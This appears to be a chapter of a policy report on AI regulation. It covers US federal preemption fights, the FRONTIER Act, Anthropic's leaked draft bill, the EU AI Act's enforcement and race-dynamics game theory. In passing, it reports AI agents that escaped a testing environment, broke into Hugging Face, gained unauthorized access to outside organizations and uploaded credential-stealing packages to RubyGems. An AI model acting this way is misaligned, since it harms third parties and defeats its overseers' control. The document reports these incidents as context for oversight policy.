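Developers disagreed about the moratorium. In March, OpenAI had asked the White House for relief from state laws in return for voluntary cooperation. In June, the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the Senate to pass the moratorium. Amodei opposed it in the New York Times. CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reports that he described an alarming internal test of Anthropic's newest model and asked Congress for transparency rules instead. *In 10 years, all bets are off* (Edwards,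 2025) reports that he thought AI was changing too fast for such a long freeze. But he accepted that a federal transparency standard could replace state laws.

On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. The margin overstates the opposition. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's main advocate, had negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. After she backed out, even Cruz voted to remove the moratorium.

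Amodei's warning probably had little to do with the result. Republican governors and attorneys general from both parties had defended the states' right to make their own laws, and Blackburn talked about protecting children and musicians. They would have objected to the moratorium even if no developer had warned of catastrophe.

### An order against state laws

President Trump tried another approach on December 11, 2025, with an executive order that directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome laws and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Two White House advisers, one of them David Sacks, were to propose a federal law that would override state rules except those on child safety.

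A president cannot void a state law by order, so the task force would have to persuade judges that each law was invalid. States kept legislating despite the threat. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois adopted its stricter law the following July.

### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members from each party joined them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks or face fines of up to $1 million a day. These developers would also have to undergo audits by organizations licensed by the Center for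 AI Standards and Innovation.

In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate AI model development for three years, though they could still regulate how people use the models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could void all three state laws on frontier developers. Trahan's office instead said that the bill would "federalize" those laws.

Preemption drew opposition from people who otherwise disagreed about AI. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, called it a "generational mistake" that would turn a minimum standard into a maximum. His group was already running advertisements against it in Trahan's home state. Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it did too little to justify overriding the states. Other House Democrats rejected the draft within hours,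 according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Representative Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

On July 23 the same six members introduced the safety part of the draft as a separate bill, H.R. 9925. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) divides developers into three tiers, and each tier adds duties to those of the tier below. The bill's money thresholds apply to the previous three years combined.

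| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimums; hire a yearly auditor; register with the government |
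| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Let a licensed organization assess its safety at least every six months |

The yearly audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, as in Illinois. The licensed assessors would judge whether the framework itself is good enough, including for models that the company uses only internally. They would have access to unredacted records and to staff. If they found an imminent catastrophic risk, they would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

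This resembles Ball's proposal for government-authorized private inspectors, except that inspection would be compulsory for the largest companies and the inspectors would get the protection from lawsuits that Ball had offered to developers. People harmed in a catastrophe could sue an inspector only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. An inspector could still lose its license if it approved models that turned out to be unsafe.

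Assessors would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $200 billion in benefits but had a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, so the model would pass, although few people would call it safe. Assessors may also disagree widely about both the benefits and the risk. The Commerce Department could write rules on when a company must make the changes an assessor recommends, but the bill doesn't order companies to make them.

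The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. The first order would take effect as soon as the company received it and could last 45 days. The company could ask for a hearing, but during that time it could challenge the order in court only on constitutional grounds. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it. A judge could overturn a final order only if it was unlawful or unreasonable. Defying an order could cost $10 million a day, and people who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

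No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to explain each order to the company and notify Congress within three days. The Commerce Department had restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026 without disclosing its reasons, and that restriction would not have met this standard. But an administration might be able to avoid the new rules by citing a different kind of danger.

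The terms of preemption changed between June and July. The FRONTIER Act would override state rules on only three subjects: disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the target. However, preemption no longer has a three-year limit, so states would lose these powers until Congress restored them.

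The bill also lets the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them. If developers learned to train a dangerous model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, only Congress could bring it under the law, and states could not require its developer to publish tests or report incidents.

Even so, the bill is stronger than the three state laws it would replace, because it has larger fines, assessors who can criticize a weak framework, and a power to block models.

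### Support and present status

The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, citing an AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment "just this week". The incident gave the sponsors an argument for the bill, but they had published its core seven weeks earlier.

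Their announcement quoted no AI company. Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, credited researchers, experts and advocacy groups with improving the June draft. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill the most promising proposal so far, because it licenses assessors instead of writing technical standards into law.

*Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and one of the sponsors, wanted a committee to start amending the bill in September and to add language on containing AI models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action by September 9 beyond the bill's referral to two House committees. At the end of November, VandeHei and Allen reported that there was still no new federal law.

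### What Anthropic's draft said

On October 16 Politico published a confidential draft that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Anthropic confirmed that it was circulating the text, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026). In June the company had said that state rules should stand unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous as the company's own published proposal (Quartz, 2026). The draft is therefore a test of what Anthropic would accept in practice.

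Under Anthropic's leaked bill, the government could block a model only if the danger was foreseeable and imminent, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and to threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. No publicly known AI accident had done that much harm, 陈 (2026) observed in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, written for the Chinese site Huxiu. But the test concerns what a model might do next, so a minor break-in could count as evidence of a much larger danger.

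The FRONTIER Act uses the same numerical thresholds, although its list of dangers is longer and includes chemical and nuclear weapons. So the thresholds do little to explain why safety advocates preferred it.

Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the judge would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available.

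The important difference is that the FRONTIER Act makes a company stop first and argue afterward, whereas Anthropic's draft would let the model stay in use until a judge ruled. A government mistake could therefore cost a company weeks of sales under the FRONTIER Act, while Anthropic's draft could leave a dangerous model running during the hearing.

Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but certify their own qualifications. The companies they checked could pay them, provided the payment did not depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Licensing reduces that temptation because an evaluator that is too lenient can lose its business.

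This clause was also weaker than Amodei's June proposal, under which the government would authorize and inspect private testers.

The draft would preempt state rules on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports, much as the FRONTIER Act would. It would also prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin argued that this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model.

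The table compares the two texts. The coverage thresholds for Anthropic's draft come from 陈's description of the company's June framework, on which Anthropic based the draft.

| Question | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for companies that spend heavily on AI | Models above 10²⁵ operations from companies with over $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly research spending |
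| What must they do? | Meet federal minimum standards; report incidents within 72 hours | Write their own safety frameworks; report incidents within 15 days |
| Who checks? | Yearly auditors, plus licensed assessors for the largest companies | Evaluators who certify themselves |
| Can anyone block a model? | The Secretary of Commerce, with court review later | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
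| What are the penalties? | $1 million a day, or $10 million a day for defying an order | Leaves lawsuits under state common law in place |
| Does it override state law? | Yes, on three subjects | Yes, on the same three, and on suspending a model |

The 15-day deadline is the one Anthropic had requested from California in 2024.

Critics did like some of the draft. Hashim thought it improved on the FRONTIER Act in how it protected AI companies against security breaches and dealt with containment failures and AI that automates AI research. But he objected that it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or update the definition of a safe model, so with state laws gone, only Congress could tighten the rules. He also noted that the FRONTIER Act was written before most of the summer's incidents, so he expected a later draft to be stronger.

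### Anthropic's defense

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement. Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces it with his own replies in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said congressional offices had wanted to see what the June framework would look like as a bill. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing AI were too new to put into legal language.

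Cimino said the company still wanted Congress to override state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. He compared this to federal nuclear safety rules. He promised to rewrite the preemption section to clarify that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut its models down. He also said that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any safety law unless it limited regulation elsewhere.

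Cimino wanted judges to rule quickly on blocking a model in an emergency, but also to guard against abuse. He compared this to the process for urgent workplace dangers, in which officials go to court. Mowshowitz replied that workplace accidents are limited in scale, while some AI failures might be impossible to undo. He preferred to stop the model first and let the company challenge the order quickly.

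Anthropic has some reason to fear that the government might abuse a power to block models. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* noted that the company was already fighting the Pentagon in court when it published its June framework. Days later, the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce secretary the power to suspend a model. A company in Anthropic's position might want a judge involved even if it sincerely wanted dangerous models stopped.

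That explains the court clause better than it explains self-certified evaluators, which do not protect a company from a hostile president. A wish to burden competitors does not explain the evaluators either, since easy audits would be cheap for everyone. 陈 argues that the draft would favor established companies, because they could adapt at the lowest cost while newcomers faced high entry costs. Yet by 陈's count, only about five companies are big enough for the framework to cover. Self-certification fits a wish for light rules better, though careless drafting is also possible.

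Amodei gave a version of the second explanation on December 7. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he had not read the draft. He said his team had gone beyond its task by turning concepts into a complete document and had made the preemption language too broad. He added that Anthropic's position had not changed.

If Amodei is right, the draft is weak evidence of his wishes, but it still shows what Anthropic's lobbyists were offering Congress while he was publicly calling for a slowdown. A lawmaker who received the draft had no way to know that the chief executive hadn't read it. The backlash had an effect. Anthropic promised to revise the text within days, and the outline Amodei published on November 30 was much stricter.

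### The White House Accord

While Congress was considering these texts, the administration made its own agreement with the companies. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before knowing what the standards require.

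The accord could make a law easier to pass, because a company that has already hired an auditor has less reason to fight a bill that would require one. The audits would also give auditors experience and show Congress which checks are useful. There is a partial precedent from 2023, when seven companies made voluntary promises to President Biden three months before he issued a binding executive order. The promises did not prevent the order, but no statute followed.

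The accord could also take the place of a law. Opponents of the FRONTIER Act can now say that companies already have auditors, and a president who negotiated the agreement may see no need for a statute. The accord gives nobody the power to block a model, and a company that leaves it faces no fine. Trump's June order also relied on voluntary cooperation, which supports this second possibility.

The accord will look like a first step toward regulation if the companies that signed it lobby for a bill that makes the same duties binding, and like a substitute if they cite it as a reason to oppose the bill.

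### Sacks's charge

Well before he attacked Amodei's November outline, Sacks accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He wrote this in October 2025, two weeks after California adopted SB 53. He also blamed the company for most of the states' activity on AI, which he said was hurting startups.

The history of state legislation only partly supports this claim. Anthropic shaped California's bills and endorsed SB 53, but most state AI bills in 2025 did not concern frontier safety, and no evidence suggests that Anthropic was behind them.

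His objection about the cost to small companies mostly does not apply to the two federal texts, because neither would make a small startup pay for audits. The FRONTIER Act would require audits only of companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI, and Representative Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, supported it partly because it spares startups.

Sacks has a point about one detail. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model includes the computing power used to train the original model as well as any used for later changes, so a small company that customized a downloaded frontier model might count as a frontier developer. It would then have to publish a report on the model and report serious incidents, a modest but real burden. A clause exempting small adaptations, like the $10 million minimum that Anthropic proposed in California, would solve the problem.

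In October, safety advocates made nearly the opposite accusation, that Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of strong rules. Their charge fits the published draft better than Sacks's, because the draft's most disputed clauses would have made the rules less burdensome for every large developer, including Anthropic.

### The Congress that begins in January 2027

Any bill that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, expires, so the FRONTIER Act's sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers from that day and choose which bills committees consider, so they have less reason to accept a compromise in December when they could write a stronger bill a few weeks later.

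Democrats will still need Republican help, because Trump can veto a bill and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, a tactic for blocking a vote. Trump's December 2025 order asked for a federal law that overrides state rules, so he will probably want this preemption in return for his signature. But Democrats rejected the June draft largely because of preemption, and three large states now have laws that it could override.

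A deal would therefore need federal rules strong enough to justify what the states would give up. The FRONTIER Act's rules are stronger than those in Anthropic's draft, and Amodei's November outline, which includes speed limits and waiting periods, would be stronger still. None of the three has passed a committee vote, so it is unclear how much safety regulation Republicans would accept in exchange for preemption.

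Amodei said in December that he would personally lobby Congress and the states in the coming months. His involvement should make it harder for Anthropic to blame its staff if another of its drafts is weaker than his essays.

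## How did developers shape the EU's rules for general-purpose AI?

Congress is still debating who should be able to block a dangerous AI model, but the European Union has already given that power to its executive, the Commission. The power comes from the AI Act, which the Commission originally proposed in 2021 to regulate uses of AI. The proposal would have imposed strict duties on a company that sold software for sorting job applications, because hiring counted as a "high-risk" use, but almost none on the maker of a general-purpose model such as OpenAI's GPT-3, which has no particular use.

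### From uses to models

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that legislators added a section on models after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. They had already been considering general-purpose systems. Perrigo (2023), in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, quotes the Commission's record of a June 2022 meeting at which OpenAI's staff worried that such systems would count as high-risk.

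The best-known warnings from developers came too late to start this change. Two committees of the European Parliament approved duties for makers of "foundation models", another name for general-purpose models, on May 11, 2023. Altman asked the US Senate to require licenses for AI five days later, and the one-sentence statement on extinction appeared at the end of the month. ChatGPT is a better explanation because it showed legislators that people could use a single model for hundreds of purposes. The warnings may still have won some votes in June, when the full Parliament approved its version of the Act.

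### What OpenAI and Google asked for

In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a seven-page white paper. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 "is not a high-risk system" by itself, although a customer might use it in high-risk ways. The company asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classified a system as high-risk if people could mistake its text or images for human work. It also wanted exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check, and permission to update a model quickly for safety reasons without waiting for officials to assess the change.

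OpenAI supported these requests by describing its own precautions, such as a ban on generating images of specific people, and seemed to suggest that these were enough to keep its systems out of the high-risk category. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, summed up OpenAI's message as "trust us to self-regulate". Yew and Judge describe the same pattern in the United States, where companies use voluntary safeguards to argue against binding ones.

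Google and Microsoft wanted the strictest duties to fall on companies that put a model to a high-risk use rather than on the companies that build it, which are often larger.

The text that Parliament approved on June 14, 2023, gave OpenAI much of what it had requested. It no longer classed general-purpose systems as high-risk by default, dropped the amendment OpenAI disliked, and exempted systems that merely help a person make a decision. Makers of foundation models got a shorter list of duties, including assessing risks and disclosing whether they had trained on copyrighted material. OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported treating these models as a separate category.

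The documents show that the text matched OpenAI's requests, but not that OpenAI caused the changes, because larger companies had asked for similar things. Parliament still put some duties on the makers of models, even though Google and Microsoft had argued against this.

Critics saw OpenAI as hypocritical for calling for regulation in public while seeking lighter rules in Brussels. The white paper is weak evidence of that. OpenAI wrote it two months before releasing ChatGPT, and it would be consistent to oppose strict duties for GPT-3 but want licenses for much more capable models. Altman's behavior in May 2023 is harder to defend. Within weeks of proposing licenses to the Senate, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the threat.

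### The push for self-regulation

Parliament then had to agree on a text with the member states' governments. On November 9, 2023, Germany, France and Italy turned against binding rules for foundation models, and Parliament's representatives reportedly ended a meeting two hours early because there was nothing left to discuss. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) attributed the reversal to pressure from national AI companies.

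France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation* reports that they argued the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself. Google and Microsoft had made much the same argument.

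The governments had local companies to protect. Fortune (2023) noted that Germany championed Aleph Alpha, a developer with funding from the industrial giants SAP and Bosch. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, led the lobbying for the French developer Mistral. Both companies feared that heavy regulation would put them at a competitive disadvantage. But the governments' plan would also have helped their American competitors, because the Act could have covered the ChatGPT app but not GPT-4, the model inside it.

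Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, quickly objected that nobody outside a company would check whether it followed its code. On November 28 a group of AI experts wrote to the German government to warn against dropping foundation models from the Act. If warnings about powerful models affected the EU's law, they probably mattered most at this stage, when legislators were deciding whether to keep rules they had already drafted. But this warning came from experts, while developers were lobbying against these rules.

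Under a compromise that negotiators reached in December 2023, every maker of a general-purpose model has basic duties, and makers of models with "systemic risk" have more. The Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10²³ computing operations, according to EU Reporter's *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply* (2025). Under Article 51 of the Act, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a hundred times as many. The Commission can also classify models below that threshold as posing systemic risk. The threshold in the American state laws is ten times higher than the EU's.

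The basic duties are to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

The threshold probably spared Mistral and Aleph Alpha the heavier duties at first, although they did not get the self-regulation that the three governments had sought for them. Few models were large enough to meet the threshold in 2023, and the leading American developers were the most likely to have trained them. The rule therefore burdened the two companies' foreign competitors more, as expected under the theory of raising rivals' costs. It also had a safety rationale, because the largest models were generally the most capable.

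### Who signed the Code of Practice

The Act sets out what developers must achieve but gives few details on how. The European Commission therefore asked 13 independent experts to write a voluntary Code of Practice, with input from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and other groups, according to its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the code.

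The March 2025 draft of the code moved large-scale discrimination from the risks that every signatory had to assess to an optional list, a change relevant to the complaint that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. The final code concentrates on chemical, biological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Developers warn about most of these. But so many parties took part in the process that it is hard to attribute the change to developers.

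The code of practice came out on July 10, 2025, about two months late. CCIA Europe, which represents large, mainly American technology companies, still called the code's burden disproportionate, according to Agence Europe's *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector’s major players*.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed the EU's AI Code of Practice, but Meta refused. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and said "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). He also argued that the code demanded more than the AI Act did. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the rest "overreach", according to TechInformed, which found no Chinese companies among the first signatories.

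A company's public arguments did not predict very well whether it would sign the code. The signatories included both developers that had warned of catastrophe and developers that had appealed to European competitiveness. xAI accepted only the part of the code about catastrophic risk.

Signing the code of practice is weak evidence that a company wants strict rules, because a company that refuses must still obey the Act and prove its compliance some other way. Bertuzzi (2025) noted in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. OpenAI also gave a commercial reason for signing. It saw the code as a workable way to meet the rules while expanding in Europe, according to The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty*.

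### A delay for uses but not for models

In the summer of 2025, Mistral and other European companies asked the EU to delay the AI Act by two years. The Commission declined, but that November it proposed postponing part of the Act. The resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, appeared in the EU's official journal on July 24, 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

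The omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or assessing loans, from August 2026 to December 2027. Companies that build AI into products the EU already regulates have until August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the technical standards companies needed to prove compliance were not ready, and companies and governments had complained about the pace. In a January 2026 policy paper, OpenAI (2026) welcomed the Commission's steps to ease deadlines and called for more simplification. It also pointed out that it was the first American developer to sign the code.

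The omnibus did not postpone the duties of model makers. It also expanded the role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces those duties, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The result is nearly the reverse of the EU's 2021 plan. The EU can now penalize model makers, while most companies that use AI for high-risk purposes have another year to prepare. This order is safer in the game-theory model by Laufer and colleagues, where a weak rule does not backfire if it applies only to the developer.

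The table compares what companies and governments asked for with the law as it stands in December 2026.

| Request | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default | OpenAI | Granted |
| Exempt minor uses in hiring and education | OpenAI | Largely granted |
| Put the strictest duties on companies that apply a model | Google, Microsoft | Partly granted, but model makers have duties of their own |
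| Exclude open-source software | Google | Partly granted, with lighter duties for open models that lack systemic risk |
| Rely on codes of conduct without penalties at first | France, Germany, Italy | Refused, though the Act has a voluntary code and delayed fines by a year |
| Delay the Act by two years | Mistral and others | Refused for models; 16 months for many high-risk uses |

The competitiveness argument had the more visible political effect, since it helped turn three governments against a central part of the Act. OpenAI's narrower requests match the final text better. Legislators probably found it easier to adjust a definition than to leave the world's best-known AI products out of the Act.

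All the requests in the table were for lighter duties. A Commission source who knew about the June 2022 meeting told Perrigo, "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like." The European case therefore shows that legislators can impose duties on model makers without a leading developer's endorsement, but it cannot show what happens when a developer warns of danger and lobbies for a strict rule, as Anthropic later did in the United States.

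### How strong the rules are

The scores below use the same 0-to-3 scale as the table of American state bills and apply to models with systemic risk.

| Question | The EU's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the rule cover? | Models above 10²⁵ operations and others the Commission adds, but coverage of unreleased models is disputed | 2 |
| What must they do? | Test for and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report incidents, with the details in a voluntary code | 2 |
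| Who checks? | The AI Office, which can demand documents and access to the model | 2 |
| Can anyone block a model? | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it, but does not approve it before release | 2 |
| What are the penalties? | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue | 3 |
| Does it override other rules? | It generally stops member states from adding their own restrictions | 1 |

These scores are close to those of the version of SB 1047 that Newsom vetoed. The EU's fines can be much larger than those in the state laws that passed. A company with $10 billion in revenue could owe up to $300 million under the EU's rules, compared with at most $1 million under California's SB 53.

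The low score on the last question reflects a bargain in which member states gave up most of their freedom to write separate rules in return for a common rule backed by real powers. Congress has not managed to strike such a bargain.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for model developers took effect on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them for another year. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, from the Commission, describes technical discussions with developers as the "first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough.

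The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). When a reporter asked about OpenAI's runaway agents on September 11, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was time for developers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Like officials in Washington, Regnier was responding to an incident rather than a developer's prediction.

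By October the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was also investigating Anthropic, because one of its models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. The Commission's tech chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

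The Commission may not have clear authority over such incidents. The Act mainly covers models that a company has put on the EU market, and some lawyers think its research exemption covers testing before release. OpenAI never intended to release the model most responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part and went on sale during the incident, which gives the Commission a stronger case. LawAI favors a broader reading of the Act that would also cover internal models.

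The duty to report incidents is just as uncertain. Legislators wrote the definition of a "serious incident" for products built on AI, before they added the rules for models. The definition covers deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property. But "property" seems to mean physical objects, and the agents damaged none. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines do not bind the courts.

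OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in but did not report an incident in May, when its agents uploaded hundreds of packages to RubyGems, a registry where programmers share code. Some of the packages tried to steal users' credentials.

The Act is therefore least clear about one of the dangers that developers now stress most, a model that causes harm before its release. This is most likely because the Act began as a law about products on sale. Congress could avoid this problem by passing the FRONTIER Act, which covers models that very large developers use only internally.

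The AI Office also has few people. In July it had 34 employees working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more. By November it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how many incidents there had been and what the companies had changed in response. That month, several advocacy groups, members of the European Parliament and researchers wrote that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to check those declarations and to follow its questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or recalls (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

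The argument that Mistral and Aleph Alpha made in 2023 still influences policymakers in Brussels. Fears about competitiveness have slowed the Act's implementation, according to a New York Times investigation summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). As of late September, the Commission's leaders had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly, because they worried that doing so would hurt the EU economically and geopolitically if other countries did not follow.

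## If one company holds back, do its rivals gain?

Companies, like the EU's leaders, worry that if they hold back, others may not follow. The employees who signed the July 2026 letter said "intense competitive pressure" kept any developer from slowing down alone. Axios compared the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a puzzle in game theory in which two players each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off.

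### A race between two companies

Suppose two developers must each decide whether to test a new model for six more months or release it now. If they make the same choice, each sells $10 billion worth of access. If only one releases early, it takes $5 billion of the other's sales. Each early release also makes an accident more likely, at an expected cost of $3 billion to each company. These figures are invented. The table shows what each company earns, in billions of dollars.

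| | B keeps testing | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps testing** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 2, B earns 12 |
| **A releases early** | A earns 12, B earns 2 | A earns 4, B earns 4 |

Whatever B does, A earns $2 billion more by releasing early, because it gains $5 billion in sales and adds only $3 billion to its own expected losses. It ignores the $3 billion it adds to B's expected losses and any harm to the public. B reasons the same way, so both release early and earn $4 billion each, instead of the $10 billion each they would have earned if both had tested.

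A law that fined companies more than $2 billion for releasing early would change the result. Both companies would test and neither would pay the fine, so both would want the law. Amodei makes a similar argument in his September essay, writing that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

A large lead could also remove the incentive to race. If customers were so attached to the leading company that releasing early would shift only $1 billion in sales, neither company would find it worth the risk.

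Fear of an accident has the same effect if both companies share it. If each expected an early release to cost it $6 billion instead of $3 billion, both would keep testing without a law. But if only A believed the higher figure, A would test, B would release early, and A would lose $5 billion in sales to B. A developer's warning therefore does more good in this game if it convinces the developer's competitors.

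Real companies release new models every few months, so they can respond to what a competitor did last time. Suppose each company keeps testing until the other cheats by releasing early, then releases early itself in every later round. Cheating would earn a company an extra $2 billion once and cost it $6 billion in every later round. A company would therefore keep testing if it valued each round's profit at least a quarter as much as the previous round's. This works only if the companies can detect cheating, which is one reason Amodei wants evaluators inside every developer.

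### What the race models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI would not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The model also includes "enmity", which ranges from 0, where a team would not mind a competitor's success at all, to 1, where it would consider that success as bad as a disaster.

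If everyone knows everyone's skill, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. For example, with enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses safety of 0.4. The second team could overtake it only by cutting its own safety to 0.2, which would give it a 20% chance of a success worth 1. If it lets the leader win, it has a 40% chance of an outcome worth half as much, so it gains nothing by overtaking. If the leader chose any more safety, the second team would try to overtake it. At the same enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.5 could be completely safe without being overtaken.

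More teams, more enmity and more information about the teams' skills all make a disaster more likely. Armstrong and colleagues found the effect of information surprising. Suppose there are two teams with enmity of 1, and each team's skill is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 2. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, the formulas give full safety and no risk. Adding a third team raises the risk to one in three. With two teams whose skills are public, the average risk is about 42%, because the teams often learn that they are close in skill and cut back on safety.

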